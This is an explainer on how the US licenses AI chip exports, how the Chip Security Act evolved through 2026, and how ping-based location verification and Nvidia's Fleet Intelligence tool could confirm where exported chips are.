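# Conditioning AI chip export licenses on hardware-enabled safeguards

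## How AI chip exports are licensed and what a condition adds

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted which foreign buyers can have them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of these chips and other dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS can refuse a sale, approve it, or approve it with conditions. Some conditions now under discussion would require a hardware-enabled safeguard, which is a function of the chip, its firmware (the low-level software built into it) or an attached device that proves something about the chip's location or use, or limits either one.

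The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons for the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that set most of their current terms. Models trained on advanced chips can help a military design weapons and surveillance systems, and BIS holds that China seeks the chips to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. BIS also wrote that it did not want to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade. The security and economic aims conflict in many individual sales, and conditional licensing is an attempt to serve both.

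### Which chips need a license

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a classification number. Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090, so ordering a finished server instead of loose processors does not avoid the controls.

What puts a chip in 3A090 is mainly its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

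TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural networks consist largely of this arithmetic. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the "teraflops" figure on a data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. An exporter adds up the figures for all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip can work at several bit lengths, uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

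For example, Nvidia's data sheet for its H200 data center chip lists 1,979 teraflops for 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles the chip's nominal speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. The rule counts only dense calculations, which don't skip zeros, so the relevant speed is about 989.5 teraflops. Multiplying that by 16, the bit length, gives a TPP of 15,832. The TPP is the same at 8 bits because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long.

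The threshold is 4,800, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also qualifies if its TPP divided by its area in square millimeters is at least 5.92. At a TPP of 1,600, that means an area of about 270 square millimeters or less. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers some weaker data center chips. Neither tier covers chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers.

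TPP measures only arithmetic speed. Memory speed also matters, especially for running large models, so BIS has had to add a separate limit on it where it wanted finer distinctions.

### Where the chip is going and who is buying

Whether a 3A090 chip needs an export license depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and a country can belong to several. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 contains those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. The 2023 rule requires a license for chips going to a country in any of these three groups, unless the country is also in A:5, which contains close partners, or A:6, which contains partners with fewer privileges.

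The 2023 rule set a presumption of approval for license applications for most of these destinations and a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau. The presumption of denial is close to a ban in practice, and BIS's paperwork estimates support this. When BIS relaxed the presumption for some chips in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have some chance of success.

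The license requirement also covers firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they operate, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the presumption by taking delivery outside China. BIS confirmed this in guidance of May 31, 2026, according to Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*.

Some exports that would otherwise need a license can go ahead under a license exception, a standing permission in the regulations for anyone who meets its terms. One exception, Notified Advanced Computing, covers certain powerful chips that are not meant for data centers. An exception can have its own requirements, such as notifying BIS, so an export that doesn't need an individual license may still be subject to conditions.

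### Why US law follows a chip abroad

BIS has authority over exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country, so a controlled chip stays subject to US rules through all of them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes the US agencies' phrase for this, "the law follows the goods". If a reseller in Singapore ships an H200 server to Shanghai without a license, the reseller breaks US law, even if neither party to the deal is American.

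The rules also cover chips that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. The rule is important here because Taiwanese factories make most advanced chips. BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach for advanced chips in its latest revision (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

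The original seller's responsibility does not extend nearly as far. Chips often pass from Nvidia to a server builder such as Dell, then to one of a few large distributors, and then to one of many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a reseller sells the chips, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Warning signs create a duty to inquire, and a company cannot protect itself by refusing to look. But an exporter that asked reasonable questions and got plausible answers has generally done what the law requires. The foreign reseller remains liable, and BIS can fine it unilaterally. A criminal case may require extradition, however, and tracing the chips through the reseller's records may require a foreign government's help.

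BIS can keep legal authority over a chip for years after losing track of it. License conditions are one way to keep someone obliged to report where the chip went.

### The rules since 2022

BIS issued the first controls, targeting China, on October 7, 2022. A year later, it simplified the performance test and extended the license requirement to the country groups described above. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide tiered licensing system. BIS explained at the time that the rule also added controls on the weights of some closed models, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did, though Morrison Foerster describes a long period in which companies could not tell which parts still applied. In November 2025, the Commerce Department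 approved large chip sales to companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). On November 19, 2026, it issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the public can still comment. The new rule rescinds the Diffusion Rule, restricts data centers abroad that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and adds a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" and "AI", a change that a footnote attributes to an executive order. The chips are still classified under 3A090 and 4A090.

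### Four answers to a buyer

A government that controls AI chip exports has four broad options for a sale to a foreign buyer: ban it, cap the number of chips, grant a license with conditions, or allow it without a license.

Under a ban, the government has no lawful buyers to monitor, only smugglers. A cap limits how much harm a bad decision can do, but it doesn't help the government learn what happens to the chips sold under it. License-free sale depends on trust in the buyer, though the government may still choose which buyers to trust. When the UAE moved up to Country Group A:5, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the UAE government and certain companies could receive AI chips license-free. *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that the rule widens access to license exceptions, for which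 BIS must approve each recipient by name. It corrects some press reports that the whole country could receive the chips license-free.

A conditional license falls between the cap and the license-free sale. It lets the buyer have the chips, possibly in large numbers, but imposes duties in return, some of which continue after delivery.

Export policy can combine denial, quantity limits and conditions. The clearest public example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made it possible to license sales of the H200 and comparable chips to China. It applies only to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, so the most powerful chips remain under a presumption of denial. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what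 the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. As a condition of the license, the exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips over a network, and the application must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial stake in the deal, must test samples from every shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips are what the exporter says they are.

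An exporter who meets all these conditions gets only case-by-case review, and BIS can still deny the license. The conditions also apply mostly before shipment. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200, but to know where the chip is a year later, BIS depends on the buyer's honesty and its own checks.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how typical these terms are, because BIS does not routinely publish individual licenses. One commenter on the 2022 controls asked that any published licensing data include the number of licenses issued with restrictive conditions. BIS replied that, with limited exceptions, the law requires it to withhold certain licensing information unless disclosure is in the national interest. Public debate about conditional licensing therefore relies on a few rules and announcements, and on proposals.

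### Location, user and use

A license condition can concern where the chip is, who uses it, or what they use it for. Avellar and Grunewald divide their verification methods along these lines. The division matters because a chip that meets one kind of condition can still violate another.

Even an accurate report of a server's location does not show who is using the server or for what. Suppose a Malaysian company with no troubling connections keeps a server in a data center near Kuala Lumpur, exactly where its license puts it, and rents it over the internet to a company in Shanghai. The Shanghai company may be choosing which videos to show its customers, or it may be training a model for the Chinese military. Until November 2026, such a rental would often have violated no rule. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that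 BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Whether the new rule applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters and how it uses the computing power. Commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to pick what to show people, are exempt.

Location looks like the easiest of these to check. Avellar and Grunewald assess ten methods that could be implemented within about a year. Of the six that deal with location, they rate three as highly effective: physical inspections, short-notice demands that the buyer send a chip back, and measurements of how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a known place. They rate none of the four methods for checking users and uses above medium. These ratings are their judgments, though, and nobody yet uses two of the three highly rated methods to enforce export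 controls.

### Proving a fact and preventing an act

Most proposed safeguards only provide evidence about a chip and do not prevent its misuse. Many rely on attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about its identity or state. Combined with a measurement of signal delay, an attestation can provide good evidence that a particular chip was near Abu Dhabi at a given time, but it does not stop anyone from moving the chip afterward. To prevent misuse, a safeguard would have to act on the chip itself, for example by halting it once it has used up a licensed amount of computing.

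Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how ready each is. Some kinds of monitoring are ready now, such as the usage records that cloud companies keep for billing. The least mature mechanisms include enforcement built into the hardware and metering, which records on the chip how much computing it has done. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. License conditions on chips exported next year would therefore mostly have to require evidence of compliance rather than enforcement by the hardware itself.

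Ansari argues that the standard for hardware safeguards should be evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can break. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that a check a determined smuggler could beat is still useful if beating it is expensive. They also stress that their methods only detect violations. Someone still has to investigate a suspicious result and impose a penalty.

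A license condition gives the proof legal force, because breaking the condition is itself an export violation. If a buyer has agreed to supply a signed location report every month and the reports stop, the missing report is already a breach, and BIS can act before it knows where the chips are. Without the condition, BIS would have to show that the chips had gone somewhere forbidden, perhaps by finding them in China. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make safeguards of this kind a legal requirement.

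## How a safeguard becomes a condition of sale

BIS can write a safeguard into one exporter's license, require it of buyers it approves in advance, or make it a condition of a license exception. The US government can also negotiate safeguards with the buyer's government, and Congress can require them by statute. Each route could impose the same duty, such as reporting the chips' location every month, but the route affects who must obey it, who can read its terms and how long it lasts.

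### Individual licenses

BIS writes the terms of a license, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review applications, can propose conditions. The exporter holds the license, is responsible for meeting its terms, and must tell the buyer about any that concern the buyer. BIS can also require the buyer to agree to those terms in writing. The terms are confidential, so a buyer cannot easily find out whether a rival got easier terms.

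License conditions let BIS set different requirements for each case. It can require monthly signed location reports from a little-known company and much less from one with a long record, and it can ask for more in the next license as the technology improves.

The drawback of license conditions is that they can end early. Under section 750.7(i) of BIS's Export Administration Regulations, a condition stops binding the exporter and the foreign buyer once the same goods could be exported without a license, or under a license exception that lacks the condition. This applies even to goods delivered years earlier. Both companies remain liable for earlier violations, and US rules on reexport still cover the chips. But if BIS dropped the license requirement for a country, a data center there could stop sending the monthly reports its license required, unless its contract with the seller also required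 them.

### Validated end users

A validated end user is a buyer that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled goods without a license for each shipment. A committee of officials from several departments decides who qualifies. Because the buyer makes its commitments to the US government, they bind it more directly than the terms of an exporter's license do. BIS publishes the names of approved companies and the goods they may receive, but it can set out the detailed conditions in a letter to the company.

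In 2024, BIS opened its Validated End User program to data centers. Applicants had to describe their physical security, network security and customers, submit regular reports, and let US officials inspect the site. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further with a new status, the National Validated End User. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, explains that applicants had to be able to verify that their chips had not left the intended country, and that BIS named location checks based on signal delay as one possible method. The paper calls this the most concrete recent case of BIS using a conditional export control. But BIS never enforced the rule, so the best precedent for requiring a technical safeguard from a whole class of buyers was never tested.

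BIS can withdraw validated end-user status. In August 2025 it decided to do so for the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, which had used the status to import chipmaking equipment. The threat of withdrawal matters most to a buyer that expects to need more chips. The conditions attached to the status, like those on a license, end if the goods no longer need a license.

### License exceptions

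BIS writes license exceptions into its public regulations, and anyone who relies on one must meet its terms. BIS usually does not review the sale first, so the exporter decides whether the sale qualifies and risks a penalty for getting it wrong. This saves much paperwork, but it works better for conditions an exporter can check itself, such as the number of chips in an order, than for a promise about what a buyer will do in two years.

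The Diffusion Rule had an exception for small orders. Rebuilding.tech lists it among the "major gaps" in the controls, because buyers in partly restricted countries could use it to obtain up to 1,700 advanced AI chips. BIS could have made a location check a condition of the exception.

An exception is useful only to exporters who would otherwise need a license, so if BIS lifts the license requirement, the exception's conditions no longer affect them. Newer exceptions can be more selective. For example, the wider access that the UAE gained in July 2026 involves company-by-company approval, which resembles validated status.

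### Agreements between governments

An agreement between governments can provide things that a US license cannot, such as entry for American inspectors, help from the local customs service, or prosecution of a reseller in the country where it operates. The governments may publish only a summary of the terms. The agreement binds the two states, but one of them has to put the terms into a license or its own law to bind a company. Washington therefore tends to combine agreements with licenses, as in its dealings with the UAE and Saudi Arabia over chips for G42 and Humain, the two countries' leading AI companies.

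Such an agreement can outlast a US license requirement, but if BIS no longer controls the sales, the United States loses its easiest means of enforcement, which is to delay the next shipment.

### A statute for every export

Congress can require a safeguard of every exporter through a public law, whether or not the sale needs a license. The Chip Security Act would do this. Its latest published version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dates from June 28, 2026. It covers data center chips and computers under 3A090, 4A090 and related classifications that go to any foreign country, so servers bound for London and Kuala Lumpur would both need a safeguard. Exporters would still have to meet the requirement if BIS moved a country to a more favorable group, and a breach would count as an export violation.

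BIS would still have some influence over which products the law covers, because it writes the classifications the Act relies on. If BIS raised the performance threshold for 3A090, weaker chips might fall outside the Act, although the Act also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" products.

The June text does not specify who in the supply chain would be responsible. Commerce must ask for public comment on which categories of persons the requirement covers. Each company from Nvidia to the last reseller would presumably prefer that another do the checking. The text does let Commerce demand records from anyone involved in designing, manufacturing, selling, physically securing or distributing an exported chip, which would help it trace chips through several resales.

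### How the Chip Security Act changed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, summarizes it as requiring chip manufacturers to implement "technical security measures" against smuggling. That was a fair description of the original bill, which required chips to be "outfitted with" mechanisms that implement location verification. But even this version, as published by the House Select Committee on China, defined a chip security mechanism broadly, as a security mechanism enabled by software, firmware or hardware, "or a physical security mechanism", and gave no examples.

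A July 2025 markup, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". Nobody can outfit a chip with an audit, but an audit can arguably secure one. The same draft added examples of acceptable mechanisms:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved location
- periodic certifications by an American company, or its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for, if that company keeps continuous and secure control of them
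- location checks that measure how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server
- other mechanisms that Commerce considers reliable enough

The next draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), was written in August for that year's defense bill and kept this list. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 also kept it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's main passages and compares them with the original. The table shows larger changes to the deadlines and duties. Periods run from the date the Act becomes law unless the table gives another starting point.

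| | May 2025 | July and August 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On-site audits** | Not mentioned | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| **First mechanisms required** | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year | Within one year |
| **Reports of diversion or tampering** | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | The final rule, due within one year, must require them | The final rule, due within one year, may require them |
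| **Study of stronger mechanisms** | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| **Stronger mechanisms** | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate, within two years of the study | Same | Commerce may require them, within two years of the study | Same |

Both 2025 drafts mistakenly require Commerce to report the study's results to Congress within one year, while giving it two years to finish the study. The June 2026 text gives two years for both.

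The event that triggers a report also changed. Under the August 2025 draft, a license holder had to report any credible information that a chip was away from its licensed location, that someone other than the licensed user had it, or that someone had tampered with it. Under the March 2026 text, a company must report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a "destination of concern", once the company has had reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The later text is stricter in one respect, because it requires a report of the failed confirmation even from a company that knows nothing about its chips and so would have had nothing to report under the 2025 draft.

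The newer reporting duty is also narrower. The June 2026 text defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce adds. The August draft would have required a report if a buyer moved its servers from Malaysia to Thailand without permission, or handed them to a Chinese-owned company within Malaysia. Under the June 2026 text, a mechanism could correctly confirm that the servers were not in China, and nobody would have to report either transfer under the Act. The transfer might still violate a license or other export rules, but BIS would have to learn of it in some other way.

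The study of stronger mechanisms also narrowed. The August draft omits two topics that still appear in the July markup: verifying workloads (checking what a chip is computing) and altering how illegally acquired chips work. These came closer than anything else in the bill to controlling how a chip is used. Under the June 2026 text, Commerce may still study any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use, so it could return to both topics but does not have to.

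### From the committee text to the June text

The June text weakened the committee's March version. The March text required Commerce to mandate the mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June text, Commerce had to mandate them only to the extent consistent with its own recommendations, which it would send to Congress within 210 days, so it could limit the mandate by recommending very little. The June text also made reporting of suspected diversion optional, though it had been compulsory in March.

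The Act, by contrast, became harder to waive. Under the August 2025 draft, Commerce could suspend any requirement on seven days' notice if it had extended US jurisdiction over comparable foreign chips and still found that too many of them were escaping the rules. The June text requires 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Commerce must also find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers have not dealt with the foreign competition.

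Under both versions of the defense amendment, Commerce cannot read the Act as an instruction to require a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. Neither version directs Commerce to require a hardware-based location check, which the June text describes as one that needs physical changes to hardware. The clauses do not forbid these safeguards, because the June text preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law. BIS could probably still ask for one in an individual license.

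The bill could also lead to looser controls on chips with safeguards. The August draft gave faster licensing for chips with improved safeguards as an example. The June text drops that example but requires Commerce to recommend to Congress whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries. Accepting a safeguard would not by itself give a buyer access to chips.

### Complying without a chip feature

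Under the 2026 texts, a company could meet the requirement without adding anything to its chips or having them send signals. If Commerce's rule accepted on-site audits, a seller could send someone to a data center in Jakarta twice a year to check the servers' serial numbers against a list. A large American cloud company might not need an outside auditor, since it could certify that it controls its own chips.

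Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, and that a buyer with warning can move incriminating objects before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits as well as scheduled ones for this reason. If a buyer has smuggled chips out, the evidence is more likely to be an empty rack, which the buyer would have to fill with something like borrowed servers or dummies. Auditors could make this harder by checking serial numbers and switching the machines on. The bill does not require either check, or specify how often audits take place or who carries them out.

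Commerce could fix much of this in its regulations. The Act calls for a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, and an audit announced a month ahead may not meet that standard. The June text also lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could accept certifications from Microsoft in Germany and demand surprise inspections or electronic checks from a new reseller in Southeast Asia. But a department under pressure to keep the burden low could choose the weakest option on the list, and the text would make that choice hard to challenge.

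The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) argues for leaving the method open. Chipmakers could use whatever was feasible and appropriate for their products, possibly including direct inspections, and the law would place little burden on them. The foundation concedes that location checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but points out that the hardware would need much more research. A law that named today's best method might also be out of date in a few years. Leaving the method open also has a political advantage, because opponents can't call counting servers untested or infeasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible,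 Report Says* (2026).

Because of this openness, the law might do little to promote better safeguards. If audits are enough, a chipmaker has less reason to develop a feature that its customers may dislike. The bill relies on the later study to correct this, but acting on that study has been optional since March 2026.

Rehman's other main objection is to the timetable. If the president signed the June text at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommendations by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and issue a final rule by the end of the year. The study of stronger mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028, and Commerce could wait until the end of 2030 to require them. Rehman considers this dangerously slow given the pace of AI, but notes that the dates are only upper limits and wants the public to press Commerce to move faster.

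The one-year wait before the first deadline is harder to justify on technical grounds than the longer wait for stronger mechanisms. Companies already know how to audit a warehouse, and the Foundation for American Innovation describes a working location check for Nvidia's H100 chip that a small team built in a few weeks. One year is fairly tight for rulemaking, however, with only 95 days between the proposed and final rules. The longer wait is easier to justify if the stronger mechanisms need new hardware, since Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development. Even so, data centers would be filling up with chips in the meantime, and the Act would not cover chips already abroad unless someone later reexported or transferred them.

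Rehman also wants to require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which the bill only permits. This seems the most useful of the proposed changes. An auditor needs a list to check the servers against, and without a central record BIS could not easily notice the same serial number appearing in two countries.

### The defense bill

The committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga offered the June text as an amendment to the House bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reposted by Sen. Banks's office, said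 in mid-July that the Senate's package of amendments would include the Chip Security Act and two companion bills.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes two bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines by foreign suppliers such as ASML of the Netherlands. Together, the bills would make part of the system stricter than conditional licensing, because Chinese buyers could not obtain Blackwell chips during the ban, whatever they promised.

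A related House amendment that Representative Brian Mast offered in June shows how a statute can limit BIS's freedom to relax the rules. It would write into law a license requirement for AI chip exports to countries of concern (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The amendment defines an allied country by its membership in Country Group A on January 1, 2026, so the UAE, which BIS moved into that group in July, would not count as an ally.

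On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed adding the three bills to the defense act. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and expected to release the combined text within days. The text had not appeared as of December 4, so it was still unclear whether reporting diversion would be mandatory. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the negotiators had kept the audit option. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, described a stronger law the same week, in which "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

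## Verifying where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would allow audits, but it also lists a remote check that times how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds cannot be in China. Researchers call this delay-based or ping-based location verification. A ping is a short message that one machine sends another to time the reply.

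### How the timing works

The check needs a landmark, meaning a server whose location the verifier knows, and a chip that holds its own secret key. It has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which contains a new random number, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives.
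4. The landmark tests the signature with the chip's public key, a matching number that can check signatures but cannot make them.

Because the random number is new each time, the owner cannot prepare replies in advance and leave them on a computer near the landmark. As long as only the chip has the secret key, no other machine can answer for it. The time then sets an upper limit on the distance:

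distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. The safest speed to assume is that of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond.

Suppose a server is licensed for use in Kuala Lumpur and the nearest landmark is in Singapore. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back. If the signed reply arrives in 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 900 kilometers from Singapore, which rules out Hong Kong. A reply that takes 25 milliseconds could come from Hong Kong or from Kuala Lumpur over a congested network.

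Ruling out the rest of China requires a stricter limit, because the southern tip of the island of Hainan is only about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. The table gives round-trip times in milliseconds at three speeds. Light in glass fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Internet traffic is slower because it also passes through routers and seldom follows a straight line, and a common approximation for its speed is four-ninths of the vacuum speed.

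| From Singapore to | Distance | Vacuum | Glass fiber | Ordinary internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Southern Hainan | 2,000 km | 13 | 20 | 30 |
| Hong Kong | 2,600 km | 17 | 26 | 39 |

The vacuum limit is less precise than the fiber figures, but it holds whatever connection the chip's owner has. Most long-distance internet traffic travels through fiber, and a landmark using the fiber figures could accept an 18-millisecond reply as proof that the chip was outside China. But radio links and a newer kind of hollow fiber carry signals at close to the vacuum speed, so a chip with such a connection could be farther away than those figures indicate.

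Each millisecond the chip spends signing also adds 150 kilometers to the limit, so a slow signature can make a nearby chip look as if it might be abroad. Congestion has the same effect, but it varies from moment to moment, so the landmark can reduce the error by sending many pings and keeping the fastest reply.

Adding landmarks narrows the area. If landmarks in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur each get a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometers of both cities. That area includes much of southern Malaysia and part of Sumatra, so the result easily rules out China but doesn't show whether the chip is in Malaysia or Indonesia. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that high accuracy matters most for users near the border of a controlled country. To show that it is outside China, a data center 100 kilometers from the border would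 have to answer a nearby landmark in less than 0.7 milliseconds, including the time to sign the reply.

### The H100 prototype

Much of the current interest goes back to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald also works. They conclude that delay checks are much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and that a software-only version looks feasible on chips in the near future.

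A working location check for Nvidia's H100, which a small team built in a few weeks, supports this. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the team used Google cloud servers as landmarks, so it did not have to build its own network. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary, but it showed that a chip already on the market could sign a reply to a landmark without new hardware. In *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Mulligan (2025) that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the secret key is on the silicon itself, where it is very hard to remove.

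Going from a prototype to a service for hundreds of thousands of chips is harder, and estimates of how long it would take vary. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald allow about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method's feasibility as high but allows two to four years. It also expresses doubt that the H100's protection against reinstalling older firmware is secure enough to stop an owner from removing the location feature that way. Removing it would do little for a smuggler, though, because the landmark's operator would see that the chip had stopped answering.

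### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has deployed software that could help verify a chip's location, although the company first presented it as a maintenance tool. In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional service that would let data center operators monitor their chips' temperature, power use and errors. The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on the server and sends readings to an Nvidia portal. The agent cannot change how a chip works.

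Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software would also indicate a chip's location by timing communication with Nvidia's servers. The Reuters report, published in The Star as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), quotes the company as saying there is "no kill switch". A company official described the accuracy as similar to that of other internet services. That would usually be enough to identify the country.

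Nvidia now offers the finished product, Fleet Intelligence, free to owners and operators of its data center chips. It supports the Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but Nvidia provides attestation only for the last two. On those chips, the agent collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings every day or on demand, the chip signs them, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. For an H200, the tool can report an inventory but cannot supply this signed proof. The prototype on the H100 suggests that the reason is missing software support from Nvidia, not a missing key.

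A passed integrity check shows that a chip is genuine and unaltered, but not where it is. The tool estimates location by combining its readings with signal delays and other technical measurements, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Nvidia's technical introduction explains the signed checks but not the timing, and it matters to a regulator which message is timed. If the landmark times the chip's own signed reply, the result sets a maximum distance to the chip. If it times a message from the agent, the result locates the server that runs the agent, and the regulator has to trust that the chip is inside that server.

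On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia intends customers to use it to verify their chips' identity and location in BIS audits. A license could specify the terms missing from the announcement, which Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists as a start date, the chip models covered and what happens to a company that refuses.

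### What the check would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The annual range matches Transformer's figures of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. Spread over a million exported chips, even the highest annual cost is $12.50 per chip, which is trivial compared with the chip's price.

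A summary of the IAPS paper gives a lower total, under $1 million to set up a software-only version and maintain it for several years. That figure is presumably based on far fewer landmarks, or borrowed ones. These publications all take their numbers from the IAPS paper, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The estimate did not come from a chipmaker, and the figures leave out the cost of investigating suspicious results. Still, even at ten times the estimate, the check would be cheap.

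*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared costs more systematically. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote it with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, explained the findings in an interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team assessed whether physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

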